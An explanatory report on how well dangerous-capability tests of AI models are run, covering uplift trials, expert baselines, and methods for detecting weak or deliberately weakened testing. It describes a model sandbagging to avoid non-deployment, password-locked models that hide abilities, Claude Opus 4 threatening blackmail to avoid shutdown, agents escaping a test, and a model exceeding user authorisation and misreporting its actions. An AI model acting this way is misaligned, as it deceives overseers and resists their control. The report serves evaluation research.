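A biologist who doesn't know models might give up at the first error and record a failure, even though one more message could have fixed it. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o4-mini-high to write scripts for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, a routine procedure. Some scripts failed to run, often because the model had used the wrong name for a piece of equipment. A person then pasted the error message back, and the model fixed the mistake in one attempt. All three experiments produced the right DNA. The model did worse in the automated version of the test, possibly because it didn't always check its scripts in the simulator provided.

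A tester who knows models but not biology can find a wrong answer as convincing as a right one, so she doesn't know when to challenge the model or what to ask next.

Hacking tests also need both skills. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when its scaffold condensed the earlier steps of a long break-in and kept what mattered. A professional hacker could build a realistic network, leave out that feature, and conclude that the model can't manage long attacks. An AI engineer might include the feature but not know which tools a hacker would install. Palisade Research fixed that problem when it retested InterCode-CTF.

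OpenAI tries to pass on half of this expertise. It gives outside testers guidance on getting the most from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test with its coding agent, Codex. That should prevent the most basic mistakes, but it won't help a tester who can't judge an exploit. Testers also learn only the techniques OpenAI chooses to share.

### Reviewing a test that outsiders can't repeat

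Few outsiders have the skill to test a model by training it further. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with strong machine-learning skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They rewarded the model for answering requests it would normally refuse, then trained one version on biology problems with a web browser and another on hacking challenges with a command line.

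The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could search the web, but it still scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. The hacking training barely helped. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have reached the model's maximum performance, because their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they hadn't tried restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

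OpenAI invited METR and others to review the method rather than repeat this work. It later explained that the necessary infrastructure and expertise were "not commonly available outside of major AI labs".

METR's reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, an account of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, a different model that OpenAI had trained in the same way (METR, 2025). OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counted eight as carried out and one as partly addressed.

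The review improved the test. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert standard on three of four biology tests, so the argument that a model was below the "High" threshold relied heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. METR asked for more checks on it. OpenAI fixed faults that had made the scores too high, reran the models, and added training material in which o3 had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. gpt-oss still scored below the experts.

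A reviewer can catch an unsuitable task, a missing comparison or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that such a review can't catch errors that appear only when the test runs. If a badly chosen setting had held back the training, METR would have seen a sensible plan and a low score, with little sign of the error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company checked those settings with its own researchers after the reviewers raised the matter, but the reviewers couldn't check for themselves. OpenAI turned down a recommendation to use a stronger scaffold across all the tests because it expected little gain.

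METR also never learned which scores would have put the model at "High". OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't share the thresholds or the reasons for them.

This kind of review has since become common. By November 2026, METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Repeating OpenAI's experiments would also be easier to fund now. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, although it would still need people who can run that kind of training.

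### Asking experts for their opinion

Developers also use questionnaires. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a version that didn't refuse requests and had them try biological scenarios of their own from start to finish. The specialists then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and, separately, a novice.

This makes good use of the testers' knowledge of biology, but they may not have known how to get the best answers from the model, and they had to guess what a novice would do with those answers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds that people who judge a model's answers can be biased or lack knowledge, and that biosecurity experts disagree widely about how much AI increases risk.

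Their guesses about novices can also be far off. In 2025, the research group Active Site tested in a trial whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in prediction) expected 12% of the beginners to complete the core work with only the internet and 27% to complete it with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

### Trials with beginners

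An uplift trial replaces the guess with a measurement. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as

*U* = *H*_AI / *H*,

where *H*_AI is how well people do with the model and *H* is how well they do without it. A value of 1 means that the model made no difference. Because *H*_AI comes from people using the model, it depends on their effort and skill as well as on what the model can do.

Early trials gave mixed results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI trial in which GPT-4 gave 100 participants at most a slight advantage, and an exercise by the research organisation RAND in which AI made no significant difference to attack plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's 2025 results, in which people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Claude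 Sonnet 4. Anthropic also ran a laboratory trial with eight people and found no evidence of uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise the developers' trials for having too few participants, lacking control groups or using inconsistent methods.

Two more trials came out in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gave beginners work they could do on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial.

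| | Computer trial (Zhang) | Laboratory trial (Hong) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153, mostly undergraduates |
| Work | Eight sets of biology questions and coding tasks | Five procedures resembling steps in making a virus, with harmless materials |
| Time | Up to 1.5 to 13 hours per task | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Pay | $28 an hour, or $50 for coding tasks | An hourly rate plus a completion bonus |
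| Preparation for using AI | Some had tested models or written prompts before | Four hours of training for everyone |
| Without AI | About 5% accuracy | 6.6% completed the core work |
| With AI | Just over 17% accuracy | 5.2% completed the core work |

Zhang and colleagues describe the people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high as that of people without AI, which is still a large effect.

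But the models often scored higher alone than people did using them. On a molecular biology test, participants with AI averaged 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. On another test, LAB-Bench, participants with AI scored 42% and the best model alone scored 61%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, people using AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, so a person can sometimes improve on the model's score.

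In the laboratory trial, both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests turned off. Nobody taught either group any laboratory technique. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, 13 in the AI group and 12 in the other, and Hong and colleagues counted them as failures.

The core work had three parts: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only four of 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of 76 without it. Of the AI users, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. AI users also got further on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the procedures into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

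### What a small effect means

The laboratory trial couldn't reliably detect a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues had designed it expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core work. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group.

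The trial is better evidence against a very large benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect a safety trial should be able to detect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold result in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold effect therefore looks unlikely for beginners using the models of mid-2025, but the trial provides little evidence about later models or trained scientists.

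The models' errors probably caused some of the weak result. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group ordered its first materials sooner but chose the right ones about as often as the other group. A trained biologist might have noticed the errors and asked again, so the participants' lack of knowledge made the errors more damaging.

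The participants may also have used the models badly. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors points out that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although pictures might have helped the models work out what had gone wrong. Yet people who uploaded more pictures or used the models more weren't significantly better at growing cells. Heavier use could still have helped, but this comparison would hide the benefit if people who were struggling asked for more help.

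A few skilled users can be a concern even when the average effect is small. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 10% to 30% for anyone who uses it well, but only a quarter of participants do, and the others gain nothing. The AI group will succeed 15% of the time, so the measured uplift will be 1.5 times, although skilled users are 3 times as likely to succeed with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the model alone as well as people with and without it, which would show how much of the model's ability is lost when people use it. Testing the model alone in a laboratory would require a robot or a person who follows its instructions exactly.

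A tester's lack of skill can also hide a difference between two models. If participants can't get good work out of either model, the two will look alike. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial of whether its Beam model helped beginners plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. Reflection used the trial to help judge how much risk releasing Beam would add, and that risk would look small if the beginners couldn't use either model well. Reflection said that the trial wasn't statistically significant and involved no laboratory work. The trial also excluded one person who didn't finish.

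Motivation is harder to assess. Active Site's participants attended 37 of 39 sessions on average, but the bonus seems to have rewarded finishing the study, whether or not their experiments worked, and the rules banned them from studying the tasks at home. A determined attacker could study every night and continue for longer than the trial's eight weeks. But he would also have to find materials and build a laboratory, both of which Active Site provided. The trial may therefore underestimate what AI adds for a persistent attacker while overestimating how often any beginner would succeed.

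More trials would help, but people with the skills to run them are also scarce. METR's post puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Finding people who could run the trial was harder than funding it, since it took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. It also proposes starting to design trials with teams of experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success is harder to define.

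### When the people in the comparison do badly

Human underperformance can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the control group makes little effort, *H* falls and the uplift, *U*, rises. Low effort in the AI group would lower *H*_AI too, but perhaps by less, because pasting a question into a chatbot takes hardly any effort. Most of the people who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers, and they could stop once they felt they were no longer making progress. Some of the uplift may therefore have come from people without AI giving up on questions they could have answered. In a laboratory, where even the AI group has to do the work by hand, low effort is more likely to hide a benefit of AI.

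Comparisons with experts have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues report that beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had up to an hour and a half on each of those tests. The result shows that AI can make a beginner competitive with a hurried expert, but we don't know how the experts would have done with as much time as the beginners.

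Liu and colleagues tried harder to set a fair human baseline for ABC-Bench. They recruited people who could program and had a doctorate in biology or equivalent experience, and paid them $200 for each finished task, with a limit of five hours. Their average scores on the three tasks ranged from 20% to 33%, and every model beat the median expert on all three.

These experts don't seem to have rushed, even though a flat fee for finishing rewards speed, as it did for Anthropic's crowdworkers. They spent 175 hours on about 35 attempts, so most must have used nearly all the time allowed, and they earned roughly $40 an hour. A longer limit might have raised their scores more than a larger fee would have. Some of their errors were in biology and others were in programming, so they needed both skills. On a real project, a biologist could ask a programmer for help.

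Even when the experts are careful, the result can depend on which human score a developer compares the model with. On one of OpenAI's tests of practical biological knowledge, the most common answers from a group of experts scored 80%, while an individual at the 80th percentile scored 63%. OpenAI reported in 2025 that every model it compared with gpt-oss beat the individual's score, but none beat the group's. The group's score is the better comparison if an attacker can consult several specialists, and the individual's score is better if the attacker knows only one good biologist.

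## Has anyone been shown to hold back on purpose?

There appears to be no public record of anyone deliberately weakening a dangerous-capability test of an AI model. Former executives and dismissed researchers have made serious accusations against AI companies, but the best-documented ones are about skipping reviews and punishing staff, not rigging tests.

### What would count as proof

A low score can't show that anyone held back on purpose. Showing that would require evidence that someone knew of a stronger method and left it out because of the results it might produce.

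The best evidence would be an instruction to weaken a test, such as by leaving out the debugger, or a message from a tester admitting that a better scaffold would probably put the model over a threshold. Sworn testimony from someone who was present would also count, though less if the witness had fallen out with the company. The reason for a choice matters as much as the choice. During the review of its gpt-oss tests, OpenAI rejected a recommendation to use a stronger scaffold because it expected little gain. The same decision would have been sandbagging if staff had privately expected a large gain and wanted to avoid it. Nothing suggests that they did, but only the company's internal messages could settle the question.

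Without documents or witnesses, an accuser would need to show a pattern that limited resources or skill can't explain. Suppose a team tests one model on two sets of hacking tasks in the same week. For the set that will appear in the launch announcement, it uses a good scaffold and 20 attempts. For the set that decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, it uses a plain prompt and one attempt. The team has the skill, and if both sets cost about the same to run, it probably has the budget. One such choice could be an oversight, but that would be hard to believe if the team did this repeatedly and only with models close to a threshold.

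The Gujarat pollution audits showed this kind of pattern. Unconscious bias is harder to rule out in AI testing than in those audits, and a tester who sincerely thinks she has searched long enough isn't holding back on purpose.

### How investigators proved it at Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected official emissions tests. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected these conditions, it ran the pollution controls properly. On the road it turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

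The first evidence was a pattern in road tests from 2013, when researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the emissions limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens' results.

The researchers didn't know the cause, and Volkswagen gave regulators technical excuses for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, when US regulators were threatening not to approve its next models. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty and admitted that supervisors had the software designed to cheat the tests and that employees later destroyed documents. Two employees received prison sentences in the United States.

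An AI developer could cheat more easily by leaving out a scaffold, which would involve no secret software for investigators to find. They would also have no equivalent of the road test, because a second test of the AI would give only another lower bound on its capabilities.

### Making a model fail chosen tests

A developer could also copy Volkswagen more closely by altering the model. In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues used the term "developer sandbagging" for cases where the developer is responsible for the low score, and showed that it was technically possible. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the simplest method van der Weij's team used, which was to tell a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model then got questions wrong that it answered correctly under ordinary instructions.

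Van der Weij and colleagues also trained models to hide a chosen ability unless the prompt contained a password. This is more worrying for an outside evaluator, who would see no suspicious instructions. A refusal at least shows that the model might know more, whereas a wrong answer looks like ignorance. An evaluator who received such a model could find it good at everything except virology and have no obvious reason to object. (Researchers can use the same trick honestly, to plant a capability and see whether testers find it.)

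The experiments showed what a developer could do, but not that any developer had done it. Deliberately wrong answers in a transcript wouldn't prove that a person was responsible, either. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes another study in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics, then told it that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. Nobody instructed it to fail, but it did worse than without the warning, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. An investigator would have to check the model's instructions and training before blaming the developer.

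### The closest thing to sworn evidence

*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Murati testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

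According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The expert witness who discussed this claim was there to say how a nonprofit's board should respond if it was true, not to establish whether it was.

The court never settled the matter because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that this ended the case before jurors could consider the merits. Murati now runs a rival company, so her account calls for some caution. But The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023, so she doesn't seem simply hostile to him.

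If her account is right, an executive misled a colleague about a safety check, which makes deliberate interference with a test easier to imagine. But avoiding a review is different from weakening a test, and her testimony, as reported, doesn't describe anyone choosing a poor prompt or ending a search early to get a low score.

### How much silence is worth

Confidentiality could be hiding a case of a tester holding back on purpose. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements stopped staff from airing safety concerns (Improve the News, *OpenAI Whistleblowers Allege NDAs Prevent Airing of Safety Concerns*). Outside testers may need the developer's approval to publish. Two of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 linked their dismissals to their contact with outside safety groups. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of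 how he had communicated with METR, the Associated Press reported. Mikita Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to such groups, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch (2026) and two other whistleblower advocates.

OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with speaking out. The researchers feared that the episode had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

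People at AI companies often talk to journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described internal debates at the two companies. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. People willing to say that would presumably also be willing to report a rigged test if they knew of one.

How much an observer can conclude from hearing of no cases depends on how likely a case is to become public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 20% belief that someone has deliberately weakened a test for dangerous capabilities. If such a case had an 80% chance of becoming public, hearing nothing should lower the belief to about 5%. If the chance was only 30%, the belief should fall only to about 15%.

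For a single case, I think the chance of a leak is closer to the lower figure. One manager and one tester could keep it between themselves. Volkswagen's software stayed secret for about seven years, even though anyone with the right equipment could have measured the exhaust, and companies have had formal policies on dangerous-capability tests only since 2023. Musk's lawyers had access to internal documents, but his case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so they had little reason to look for missing scaffolds.

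The absence of reported cases is stronger evidence against a widespread practice than against a few isolated cases. If each case had a 30% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that ten cases would all stay hidden would be less than 3%.

### Do companies try harder on the tests they advertise?

Companies want high scores on the benchmarks in their launch announcements and often have reason to prefer low scores on danger tests. If these motives affect their testing, their results should be closer to a model's real ability on the advertised benchmarks than on the danger tests.

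To check this, an outside team could pick an advertised benchmark and a danger test that call on similar skills, such as ordinary programming and hacking. It would run both with the same strong method and record how far it beat the company's score on each. If *G* is that improvement, the quantity of interest is

*M* = *G*(danger) − *G*(advertised).

Suppose a company reports 70% on the programming benchmark and 30% on the hacking test, and the outside team gets 73% and 55%. The outside team's scores are 3 points higher on programming and 25 points higher on hacking, so *M* is 22 points. The subtraction removes some innocent explanations, because a generally better team should improve both scores. Other innocent explanations remain, since hacking may gain more from the outsiders' tools and the programming score, which started higher, has less room to rise.

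Even a large *M* wouldn't prove intent. A company has a marketing reason to spend weeks on the benchmark it advertises, and may simply give the danger test less attention. A stronger sign of intent would be an *M* that was high for models near a threshold and close to zero where crossing the threshold wouldn't hurt the company.

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and existing scores can't replace it. The most suggestive example is GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's early models. In July 2024, Chan pointed out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that OpenAI had advertised the model's score of 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-4o had reasoned step by step before answering, while its rivals hadn't. With the rivals' method, it scored 87.2%.

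OpenAI judged GPT-4 by a much stricter standard in its trial of whether the model helped people plan biological attacks. It split the task into five stages, from coming up with an idea to releasing the agent. Experts with GPT-4 did better at all five, and Chan says the combined improvement was statistically significant. But OpenAI tested each stage separately, with a correction that made the standard five times as strict (an ordinary cut-off of 5% would become 1%), and reported no statistically significant effect. If people improve a little at every stage, each result can miss the stricter cut-off even though the improvements together are unlikely to be luck.

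That difference in treatment is only weak evidence of a motive, though it looks bad. The correction is a standard way to avoid false alarms, and the two tests measured unrelated skills. OpenAI also applied the correction when analysing the results, so we can't infer much from it about how hard anyone had tried to draw out the model's ability. Chan himself warned that companies can exaggerate without intending to deceive.

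There is clearer evidence of intent at Meta, but it concerns raising scores rather than lowering them. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, said of the benchmarks for its Llama 4 model that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder. The team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks. So people at a leading developer seem to have manipulated scores when they had something to gain.

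Meta's researchers seem to have designed their weak memory-bug tests of 2024 badly without realising it. The tests gave models no tools and no room to reason, but Meta used the same setup on GPT-4 Turbo, a competitor's model. A company trying to hide its own model's abilities could have used the weak method on that model alone.

Safeguards make the comparison harder still. A model that refuses dangerous questions can get a low danger score, but safeguards don't make it refuse the questions in a mathematics benchmark. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 analysis published by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that companies were inconsistent about reporting danger scores from before and after they added safeguards. OpenAI had given both for o1, but not yet for o3. Comparing an advertised score with a danger score taken after safeguards were added would mostly measure refusals. Public scores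 therefore support the claim that companies sometimes present advertised results more favourably than danger results, but they don't show that anyone held a model back.

### When developers reported bad results

Developers would seldom cancel a launch because of a test if they routinely rigged their tests to protect launches. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding agent the following month (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorised and reporting what it had done.

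So OpenAI's staff found a problem before the launch, and executives acted on it despite the downsides. But those tests measured how the model behaved, not whether it could do something dangerous, so they don't show how hard testers tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking. OpenAI also made the decision internally. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, who welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such decisions.

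OpenAI's delay of the first Astra model in August is a similar but less clear case. The hacking tests were one reason, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company was also strengthening its security after its agents had escaped from a test. Embarrassment over the escape may have contributed as much to the delay as the capability tests did.

AISI's recent work is better evidence that testers try hard. After a model first completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, AISI built harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both Astra models broke in during every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI switched off the Astra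 models' hacking safeguards for these tests.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The network had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Both made the attack easier than it would be against a real company, so if AISI's result is misleading, it probably makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

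An institute that wanted a reassuring result would have had no reason to replace a test that models had beaten with a harder one that they might beat too. The result is weaker evidence about OpenAI's motives, because the company had already put Astra at the Critical threshold for hacking in September and another alarming hacking result did it little harm. A strong outside search in biology, where OpenAI still relies on a null result, would better test the company's good faith.

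### Testers who push for striking results

Some critics think testers have the opposite fault and overstate what they find. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI model secretly pursues its own aims, with research from the 1970s in which excited scientists overinterpreted apes' use of sign language. It criticises the scheming studies for anecdotes, missing control conditions and exaggerated conclusions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes the argument that followed. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called the testing method "effectively designed to grab headlines".

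Much of the criticism concerned an Anthropic experiment in which models read a fictional man's emails, which showed that he planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said the researchers closed off each harmless way out that a model found until blackmail was the most attractive option left. If a model tried to email the chief executive, for example, they added a line saying that he was on a plane.

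Lynch said openly that he wanted the demonstration to be as shocking as possible, to teach people about the risk. He added that the model could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger said that Anthropic had made clear this was a stress test and not normal use. Two other researchers, Ryan Greenblatt and Sören Mindermann, replied that AISI's criticisms applied to only some studies, as AISI had acknowledged in its paper. AISI had praised the control condition in Greenblatt's work.

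Whether this kind of pressure is a fault depends on what researchers want to learn. To find out whether a model *can* break into a network, testers should try everything an attacker would, and one success after 50 failures is a real finding. Researchers studying whether a model *would* blackmail its user learn much less from a success on the fiftieth version of the story, because they chose the conditions that produced it. José Orallo of the University of Cambridge told Transformer that researchers should ask how likely the behaviour is and what makes it more likely. The criticism therefore applies most to studies of what models tend to do, and is no reason for capability testers to search less. AISI's researchers now try to separate the two questions by writing down different hypotheses about abilities and tendencies before they run their experiments.

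## How can anyone check that testers tried hard enough?

Outsiders can try to find out whether a test was weak even if they can't establish why. The most direct way is to hide an ability in a model and see whether the testers find it. Whoever hid it knows the right answer and can grade the testers against it, which is impossible in an ordinary capability test.

### Planting an ability

The first studies of planted capabilities tested methods for recovering them rather than the skill of the people using those methods. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that training a model on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover its hidden capabilities, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. If researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, rewarding good answers often worked too, though less reliably.

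In 2025 Felix Hofstätter, Teun van der Weij and three colleagues built models with hidden abilities that were meant to be hard to discover, then tried several methods of bringing those abilities out. Prompting could reveal the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, but on programming problems only further training could reveal it in the most resistant models. A tester who can only send prompts may therefore miss an ability no matter how long she works.

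Those researchers knew what they were looking for, but Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind version in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which hid an ability. Another team of the same size had to work out which two. The testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models on up to 16 worked examples per test. Nobody told them between the two stages how they had done.

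| Model | Hiding an ability? | Testers' confidence that it was, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

In the first round, the testers caught one of the two models that were hiding something and raised false alarms about all three harmless ones. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was hiding the most. The other team had given some of the models odd habits to mislead the testers, such as switching languages in the middle of an argument.

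The testers exposed Cedar in the second round by training it on a single worked example, which sharply raised its scores. But they ran out of time before they could try training on the hacking tasks, and they persuaded themselves that their correct verdict on Oak was wrong. They never trained Yew. When Taylor and colleagues later did the missing training, one correct example restored the full ability of both models. The testers had a method that worked, so they probably missed Oak because they lacked time.

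More time might not have prevented every false alarm, because training also raised some harmless models' scores. False alarms matter because they reduce what a clean verdict is worth. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for this. If a method raises the alarm with probability *q*₁ when the danger is present and *q*₀ when it is absent, a null result multiplies the odds of danger by

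(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

If a method flags 90% of dangerous models (*q*₁ = 0.9) and 10% of harmless ones (*q*₀ = 0.1), a null result cuts the odds that a model is dangerous ninefold. If it flags 85% of harmless models instead, a null result cuts those odds by only a third. In the second round of the auditing game, the testers stopped suspecting one of the two hiding models and one of the three harmless ones. If those rates were accurate, a clean verdict would multiply the odds that a model was hiding by 1.5. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models (five of them from an easier practice game) are too few to estimate such rates.

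A capability tester has an easier job than these testers did, because she doesn't have to decide whether a model is hiding anything. If she routinely trains every model on worked examples, a hidden ability should show up in the score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now, but caution that the abilities they planted may be easier to recover than ones a model conceals for its own reasons. False alarms are also rare in hacking tests, because a model that hasn't memorised the secret string can hardly produce it by accident.

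### Scoring a working tester

A government institute or a funder could use planted capabilities to score the testers it hires. Suppose it mixes ten models with planted capabilities into a tester's normal work, and she finds six of them. If her true hit rate is 60%, and 30% of ordinary models have a dangerous capability, as in the earlier example, then a model still has about a 15% chance of having one after she reports finding nothing. But ten models is a small sample, so her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, and the remaining risk anywhere from 5% to 24%. If she found 60 out of 100, the range for the remaining risk would narrow to between 11% and 18%.

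A low score could come from low effort, too little time or lack of skill. The funder can partly separate these causes by giving the same tester more hours on a fresh set of models. If she then finds nearly everything, she needed more time, but if her score barely improves, she probably needs training or better tools.

Planting capabilities in some models can expose a tester who deliberately holds back, but only if she can't tell which models they are. If she can, she will work hard on those and put less effort into the rest, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an official test.

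The score also depends on how well the ability was hidden. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country, and used an automated investigator to look for them. The investigator's success varied greatly with the training method used to plant the behaviour. These were habits rather than abilities, but the same problem applies to both. A weak tester looks good when the planted behaviour or ability is easy to find, and researchers don't yet know which planted ones best resemble the abilities that testers miss in practice.

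### Estimating what two teams both missed

A second team can catch what the first team missed, as happened when Gujarat's pollution auditors were re-checked and when Project Zero reran Meta's memory tests. If both teams list their findings, the overlap between the lists also helps estimate how much neither team found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, with a method called capture-recapture. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch has a mark.

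Suppose two teams look for ways around a model's safeguards. The first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found 10 of the 20 flaws that the first team had shown to exist, so it seems to catch about half of what is there. If its 15 flaws are half the total, there are 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws between them (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain. In general, if the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws and share *m* of them, the estimated total is

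*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

With lists this short, the estimate is rough. One more shared flaw would lower it to 27, and one fewer would raise it to 33. If the lists share no flaws, the formula can't produce an estimate.

The method assumes that the teams' findings are independent, meaning that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw the first team found than one the first team missed. This assumption fails when the teams use the same attack methods. Suppose the model has 60 flaws, but both teams use a standard set of attacks that can expose only 25 of them. If the teams find 20 and 15 of those 25, about 12 flaws will appear on both lists, and the formula will give an estimated total of 25. The teams will have found 23 flaws and will conclude that two remain, when 37 do.

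Easy flaws also make the estimate too low, even if the teams use different methods, because both teams tend to find them. If the teams divide the work, they share fewer flaws and the estimate is too high. With only five shared flaws, it would be 60. So the teams should work without contact and preferably have different backgrounds. Complete independence is unlikely, so it is safest to treat the result as a minimum.

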